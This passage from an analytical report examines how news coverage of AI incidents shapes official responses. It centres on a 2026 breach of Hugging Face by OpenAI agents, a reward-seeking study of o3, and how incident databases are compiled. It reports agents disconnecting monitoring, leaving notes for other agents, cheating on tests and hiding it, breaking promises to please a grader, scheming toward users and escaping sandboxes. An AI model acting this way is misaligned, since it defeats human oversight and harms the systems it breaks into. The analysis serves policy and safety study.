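Three of those letters name their sources, which makes them unusually good evidence of what congressional staff read. The first is from Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The second is from Greg Casar and 28 other House members (Representative Casar's office, 2026), and the third is from Blumenthal (2026).

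| Letter | News outlets and podcasts cited | Other public sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July | WIRED, Reuters, Business Insider | OpenAI |
| Casar and 28 others, 10 August | Politico, Reuters, Axios, *Invest Like the Best* | Hugging Face, OpenAI |
| Blumenthal, 9 September | *The New York Times*, *Time* | METR, a site about the agents' other activity, a Hacker News thread, two posts on X |

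Some questions came directly from the coverage. Casar's group asked OpenAI to describe each case in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, because Reuters had reported that earlier tests produced such cases. They also asked about notes that Reuters reported an agent had left for other agents. Another question quotes Sam Altman, who had said thirteen days earlier on *Invest Like the Best*, a podcast about investing, that OpenAI had "paused training". The members of Congress asked whether that meant all training and whether it had resumed.

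Blumenthal's sources were more specialized, and only two were general news outlets. His letter cites a Hacker News discussion as evidence that the agents had used more websites than OpenAI had acknowledged. It also cites a post by Tomek Korbak about signs that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. Korbak, a safety researcher, later said OpenAI had fired him. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so a point about whether humans can follow a model's reasoning reached a senator's letter six days after the model's launch.

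A letter's footnotes show what staff used to support it, but not what first made them want to write it. An aide who heard about the breach from a lobbyist would still cite Reuters, because a published article is easier to defend than a private conversation.

Coverage also brought Chinese AI into the story. On 22 July Business Insider reported that it had become the "hero". Hugging Face's staff had turned to a Chinese model for their investigation because the safeguards on American models got in the way. Ogles and Ramirez cited the article when they asked how safeguards can hinder defenders. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Schiff's office published in August, senators argued that unreliable access to American models could push companies towards Chinese ones, and gave the breach as one example. The senators may have learned about the use of a Chinese model elsewhere,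 but they had made a failure of control at an American company part of an argument about competition with China.

Axios reported that Hawley, whose inquiry began in the week of Coxon's resignation, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained about redactions in the company's report. By 11 September the press was also covering the senators' inquiries, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) treated them as a sign of growing concern in Washington about AI systems that escape human control.

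Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined to attend. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that the agents had broken into Hugging Face as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on their tests, and had spent days trying to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety research company Apollo Research, described models that knowingly deceive people and called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Both witnesses made claims about alignment, although the hearing's title, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", could also have suited an ordinary cybersecurity hearing.

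The senators divided over China much as lawmakers had over DeepSeek. Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause.

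Several of the proposals were poorly suited to the breach. Senator Mark Warner wanted the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models before release. But OpenAI said it had never intended to release the experimental model, so that requirement would not have covered it. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, was also involved.) Warner would answer that secure testing with government oversight could have contained the model or revealed the problem sooner. Lieu and Moran's bill would let officials intervene once a company had lost control of a model, but only if someone noticed the loss of control. Hobbhahn's recommendations addressed what had gone wrong more directly. He called for outside evaluation throughout development and stronger monitoring during training and testing.

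In early August, Whitford (2026) pointed out in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that American lawmakers had no settled way to handle a serious incident during training or testing that did not threaten an imminent catastrophe.

Congress also took longer to act on legislation than to send letters. According to Forkast (2026), the House committee responsible for the shutdown bill had not scheduled a session to amend and vote on it by 11 August. OpenAI answered Casar's group on 31 August, and Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because the company had not released its logs. The day before Hawley's hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. The December agreement on outside auditors between the White House task force and six AI companies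 was more relevant to the cause of the breach, but it came more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

### A finding with no victim

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, it also published a study with Apollo Research on a slower-developing problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training teaches models to seek high scores from whatever is grading them. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is supposed to learn to do the task well, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards, and the resulting behaviour looks the same as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

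Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed about the grader. They wrote fictional articles, papers and textbook passages, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training instead of a simpler prompt because a capable model might recognize a prompted statement as a test and behave accordingly.

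Both copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. They could not finish the task without it. The researchers measured how far the model followed the grader by subtracting one rate of broken promises from the other:

gap = rate when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run.

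| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it expected the grader to reward. It looked honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded and usually broke its promise when it expected the opposite.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which one each model favoured, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's site. A model trained to cheat on its tests also followed the grader more than an unmodified copy did. On a question of coding style, the gap was 86 points for the model trained to cheat and 33 for the copy.

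These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The study doesn't show that a model on sale would behave this way, or that the agents in the Hugging Face breach were trying to please a grader. But it bears directly on the remedies lawmakers proposed that week, because a model that tries to please its grader could pass an audit by pleasing the auditor. Lawmakers would therefore have reason to ask auditors to test for this, or to look at versions from earlier in training.

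The finding had a publication date but no victim, culprit or loss to report. It also came from the same company, on the same day, as news of the breach, one of the biggest AI stories of the year. The reasoning in Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disaster relief suggests that the bigger story made coverage of the finding less likely. But newspapers pass over most alignment papers on quiet days too, so the breach may have made no difference.

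MLST, a machine learning podcast, spent about 21 minutes on the paper in an episode made in partnership with Apollo, though the show kept full editorial control. The partnership provided an information subsidy by giving the show access to researchers who could explain a difficult result. No major newspaper or broadcaster seems to have reported on the study, and none of the three congressional letters in the table cites it. Casar's group came closest when they asked for the "scoring incentives" OpenAI had given its models.

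Failing to find coverage or a response is weak evidence that there was none. A reporter could have described the result within a long article without naming the paper, and much of the press is behind paywalls. Staff may have read the paper for a private briefing. Letters about a break-in are also unlikely to cite a paper on training.

The people behind the research did reach Congress. Apollo's chief executive testified at Hawley's hearing ten weeks later, and in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) he thanked the senators for taking rogue AI seriously. The breach gave the subcommittee a reason to invite someone who studies deceptive models. Evidence that builds slowly can therefore reach officials through a sudden event, if the event is of the right kind and someone who knows the evidence is present.

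### The four cases compared

| | Meta's rules | Grok images | Hugging Face breach | Reward-seeking study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it became public | Reuters investigation | Images on X | Announcements by the two companies | Research paper |
| Date | 14 August 2025 | Around January 2026 | 16 and 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Focusing event? | Only through publication | Yes | Yes | No |
| First official response | 1 day | Within weeks | Within 2 days of OpenAI's announcement | None found |
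| Did officials cite coverage? | Yes | Not in the statements quoted here | Yes, with companies' own accounts | None found |
| Main official action | Demands for records, FTC inquiry, hearing, bill | Investigations, EU ban | Letters, bills, hearing | None found |
| Did it address the risk? | Mostly gathered information; Meta had already changed its rules | Directly, but enforcement is untested | Partly; several proposals did not match the breach | No |

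The letters to Meta and OpenAI came within days or weeks but asked questions, while the EU took almost a year but imposed a prohibition. The European case also had the clearest remedy, because legislators could describe the images they wanted to prevent. Nobody at the Senate hearing offered a reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning people cannot read. When Gallego asked how far off such models were, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that they already existed.

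### The bias of choosing cases where officials acted

Three of these stories are well known partly because officials responded to them. Choosing cases by their outcome makes coverage seem to influence officials more than it does. The invented figures below show why. Suppose a researcher could list 500 AI problems that arose over several years and sort them by how much coverage they received.

| | Officials acted | Officials did not act | Share with action |
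|---|---|---|---|
| Wide coverage | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Little coverage | 20 | 380 | 5% |

In this example, officials are twice as likely to act on widely covered problems as on those with little coverage, yet they ignore nine out of ten widely covered problems. Someone who picked three of the ten cases in the first cell would find that action followed coverage every time. If officials had acted on 40 of the problems with little coverage instead of 20, the two rates would be equal and coverage would make no apparent difference, but those three cases would look just as persuasive.

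The reward-seeking study adds one case where officials apparently did nothing, but it differs from the others in almost every way. It had no victims, got little coverage, and takes several minutes to explain, and any of these could account for the inaction. A better comparison would pair similar incidents that received different amounts of attention. Casar's letter mentions some candidates. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unauthorized actions during tests, and a company that tests OpenAI's models reported another incident. The letter, which is mainly about Hugging Face, gives these incidents one paragraph. They were also less serious, so a researcher would have to account for severity before attributing the difference to coverage.

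### Whether events or coverage moved officials

Officials might have acted on the same events without newspaper coverage, but this is least plausible for Meta. The risk was described in a private document, and officials learned about it because Reuters obtained and published the document. A whistleblower might eventually have taken the document to Congress, but nothing else happened on 14 August that would explain a senator's letter on the 15th.

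It is stronger for the Hugging Face breach because officials had other sources. According to Reuters, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, and Warner talked to OpenAI employees himself. Advocacy groups also pressed members directly. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation on the same day that Ogles and Ramirez asked for a briefing.

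Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July described a suspected attack by an AI agent, but the bills and letters came after 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility. If the attack alone had been enough to move officials, they might have reacted to the first announcement. This is a rough test, because the announcements were only five days apart and the second contained the important news that a leading company had lost control of its own model. Still, the timing suggests that officials responded to a particular account of the event, which included a named company and a failure of containment. That account came from OpenAI before reporters added to it.

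The effects of disclosure and press coverage are easy to confuse here. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Officials could not respond to incidents nobody had told them about. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said at the hearing that many incidents may never become public. A law requiring companies to report incidents to the government would let officials act on them without any press coverage.

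Existing plans explain much of the speed in all three cases. Warner had proposed government testing before OpenAI's disclosure. Blumenthal used the breach to argue for an AI evaluation bill that he and Hawley had introduced in 2025. The White House's system for reviewing models' cyber abilities dated from an executive order of 2 June, about seven weeks before OpenAI's admission, according to an article on Representative Lieu's office website. Markey's 2023 letter and the European Parliament's resolution fit the same pattern, as Kingdon would have expected.

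Coverage most clearly influenced the details of official responses. Reuters's report supplied the content of the first letters to Meta, and reporters' findings about disconnected monitoring and notes left by agents became specific questions for OpenAI. Congress would very likely have investigated a breach of that size even without the articles, but Casar's group would have had less to ask about.

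## News reports as the raw data of AI incident monitoring

News coverage can also reach officials through statistics. A staff member who has read no articles about voice-cloning fraud may see a chart of rising AI incidents and put it in a briefing. Two well-known sources for such charts are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on news reports, so journalists' choices about what to cover affect the incident counts.

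### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet, hoping to give AI developers the kind of shared record of failures that aviation has. It launched publicly in November 2020, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually by sending a link to an article. An editor reviews the queue of submissions and accepts or rejects each one under a growing set of rules. The editor then attaches an accepted report to an existing incident or creates a new, numbered one, so ten articles about one crash should produce one incident with ten reports. The title of McGregor's (2026) May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, referred to the number of reports collected by then, about four per incident. By mid-November, the database had reached incident number 1,828.

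Some entries do not depend on journalists. Several of the newest in November came from organizations' own notices. One was from a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall, and another was from the research group Epoch AI, after AI agents had tried to exploit its website during another company's alignment tests.

Editors also search for incidents, which affects the totals. The database added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, according to its roundup for that period, and 148 from May to July, an increase of 37 per cent. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos prompted a search through older local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

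### The OECD's monitor

The OECD leaves most of this work to software. Its monitor distinguishes an incident, in which AI leads to actual harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
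2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. The software compares the summary with earlier ones and merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

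The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. Hugging Face and OpenAI made their announcements about the July breach five days apart, so it could have become two entries unless the last step merged them. That step doesn't catch every duplicate. In early December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice.

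The monitor then held about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Around 10 November, the monitor had held about 18,935, which implies an increase of nearly 30 a day. The methodology page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily average. The databases differ in size partly because they have different rules about what to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

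### How governments use them

Governments have shown interest in both projects. McGregor gave the May talk at a workshop on AI incident management held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The database's editors have advised governments that want their own databases, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The OECD created its monitor to inform policy, and its common framework for reporting incidents builds partly on the older database's work.

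Other organizations publish statistics based on the database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify the database's reports and produce statistics for policymakers and researchers. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* takes the database's annual totals from another publication, the AI Index. Those totals can change as editors add older incidents.

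Decisions that officials based on either count are harder to find. The clearest uses concern the design of reporting systems, so the databases may have influenced what governments plan to record more than which risks they act on.

### From harms to entries

Suppose *N* harms of one kind occur in a year. People notice a share *d* of them and realize that AI was involved, and journalists report a share *c* of those. If each reported harm becomes one entry, then

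entries = *N* × *d* × *c*

The figures in this example are invented.

| Harm | Occurrences (*N*) | Noticed (*d*) | Reported, if noticed (*c*) | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 80 |
| Benefit claim wrongly rejected by software | 20,000 | 5% | 2% | 20 |
| Coding agent conceals a failed task | 5,000 | 10% | 0.4% | 2 |

Wrongly rejected claims are twenty times as common as voice-cloning fraud but produce a quarter as many entries. A fraud victim sees the money leave an account, while a rejected claimant may get a letter that doesn't mention software. Dividing the entries by *d* × *c* would recover the true number, but it is hard to measure how often people fail to notice something. If an analyst guessed that people notice 10 per cent of the wrongly rejected claims instead of 5, the estimate would fall from 20,000 cases to 10,000.

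Trends are more reliable than totals if *d* and *c* stay the same, because the same share of cases is then missing throughout. But if reporters became interested in benefits software and *c* rose from 2 to 10 per cent, the entries would rise from 20 to 100 even if the number of wrongful rejections stayed the same. *c* can also fall as a harm becomes familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes both effects in the AI Incident Database and suggests that growing under-reporting is probably much stronger.

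Wider use of AI also raises *N*. If use doubles while harm per use falls by a quarter, total harm still rises by 50 per cent. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate use and harm separately. They recommend leaving a trend unclassified when the evidence is too weak, which is more useful to an official than a trend line the evidence doesn't support.

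One entry can also stand for one harm or for thousands. The OECD's December list gave one entry to a South Korean student who cheated in an exam and one to AI-enabled fraud in Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for American chatbot conversations that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two harms, and twelve for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Most of that estimate presumably came from three entries about wider problems, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Entries rose sixfold, but estimated harms rose more than five-thousandfold, largely because someone had published a figure for the scale of the problem.

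### The case for using news

Journalists can find harms that a developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss. Allaham and colleagues, whose counts of AI risks also relied on news, point out that reporters are structurally more independent of AI companies than the companies' own researchers. Critics they cite fear that companies' risk assessments favour problems that are easy to fix. Journalists helped expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Testing the software alone could not have shown how the accusations affected those families.

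Companies also have a legal reason to keep poor records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a detailed account of how a product hurt someone could become evidence against the company in court. He proposes that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse records a company keeps to itself. They would still depend on reporters, victims and lawsuits to learn what had happened.

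Company filings are a poor substitute for news for monitoring AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When a filing did not mention the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had left out the cost. The comparison also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's owner.

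### What news misses

Because the news neglects slow harms, the incident databases do too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably under-count emotional dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion. Every case reached the researchers through a journalist, regulator, litigant or platform, and none included a child's own account.

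Language also limits which incidents are recorded, because the study's three sources, which include both databases, rely mostly on English-language material. The Kosovo search shows how much one editor can find by looking elsewhere. The OECD's automated feed may reduce this problem, since its December list included local stories from South Korea, Vietnam, Hungary and Brazil. However, it still includes only harms that a news outlet somewhere chose to report.

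Alignment failures often have no victim. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for them in conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, rather than in news reports. They searched for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour. In more than 183,420 transcripts dated October 2025 to March 2026, they identified 698 incidents, including some in which agents ignored direct instructions or lied to users.

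The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Adjusting for the growth in discussion leaves an increase of about 2.9-fold, some of which wider use of agents could explain. The 698 incidents also include disobedience without concealment, and people on X are more likely to post a surprising failure than a dull one. The method depends on what users choose to post instead of what journalists choose to report, but it can find cases that would never become news.

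The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms "realized in the real world", so a laboratory result like the reward-seeking study of OpenAI's o3 would not qualify, however widely it was reported. The OECD's hazard category is broader, but it also includes warnings by prominent people. The hazards in its December list included a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a warning about human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. A week like the one after Coxon's resignation could therefore add several hazards even if no AI system had done anything new.

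### Sources that do not depend on press interest

Officials can also learn about incidents and risks from developers, legal reports and scientific reviews. The table shows what these sources add and who controls their contents.

| Source | What it can show that news usually cannot | Who controls disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | How often a model misbehaved in a known number of tests | The developer |
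| Incident reports under California's SB 53 | Severe failures that nobody outside the company has noticed | The developer reports to the state, which need not publish individual reports |
| Incident reports under the EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models and, later, high-risk systems | Companies report to EU or national authorities, which need not publish the reports |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The strength of the evidence on a risk across many studies | Independent experts, using mostly published evidence |

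A system card can give a rate, which neither database can. For example, Anthropic reported Mythos 5.2's escapes from weakened sandboxes as a percentage of test scenarios, so readers could compare the figure with the previous model's. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and the model's awareness of tests makes the rate harder to trust.

SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers some failures of alignment, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so an experiment like the reward-seeking study would probably not be reportable.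 From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary, from which legislators could learn how common such incidents are.

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so few reports are likely before then. The wrongly rejected benefit claims in the example above would more likely come under the high-risk rules, so this gap in the news record will remain for at least another year.

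These duties are still narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, although a New York law for frontier developers takes effect in 2027. In June, members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, which would define the main types of incident and start with voluntary reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. Security reports are politically easier to collect than evidence of harm that could expose companies to lawsuits, but a government that collected only security reports would learn about stolen models well before children's dependence on chatbots.

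Company disclosures can also reach officials a second time, as news. On 4 December the OECD's monitor listed a story that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both reported that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The machine-written summary does not make clear whether the companies reported the incidents under the AI Act or simply announced them. Either way, the companies supplied the facts, so an official who treated the OECD entry as independent confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

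Of these sources, the *International AI Safety Report* depends least on recent events. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs the group of more than 100 experts behind it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisory panel. The second edition, from February 2026, warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, nine months before that problem appeared in coverage of Fable 5.2. The report can return to a risk because the evidence has grown, even if nothing has happened that week. However, it cannot force a company to reveal an incident, and the February edition was more than five months old when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
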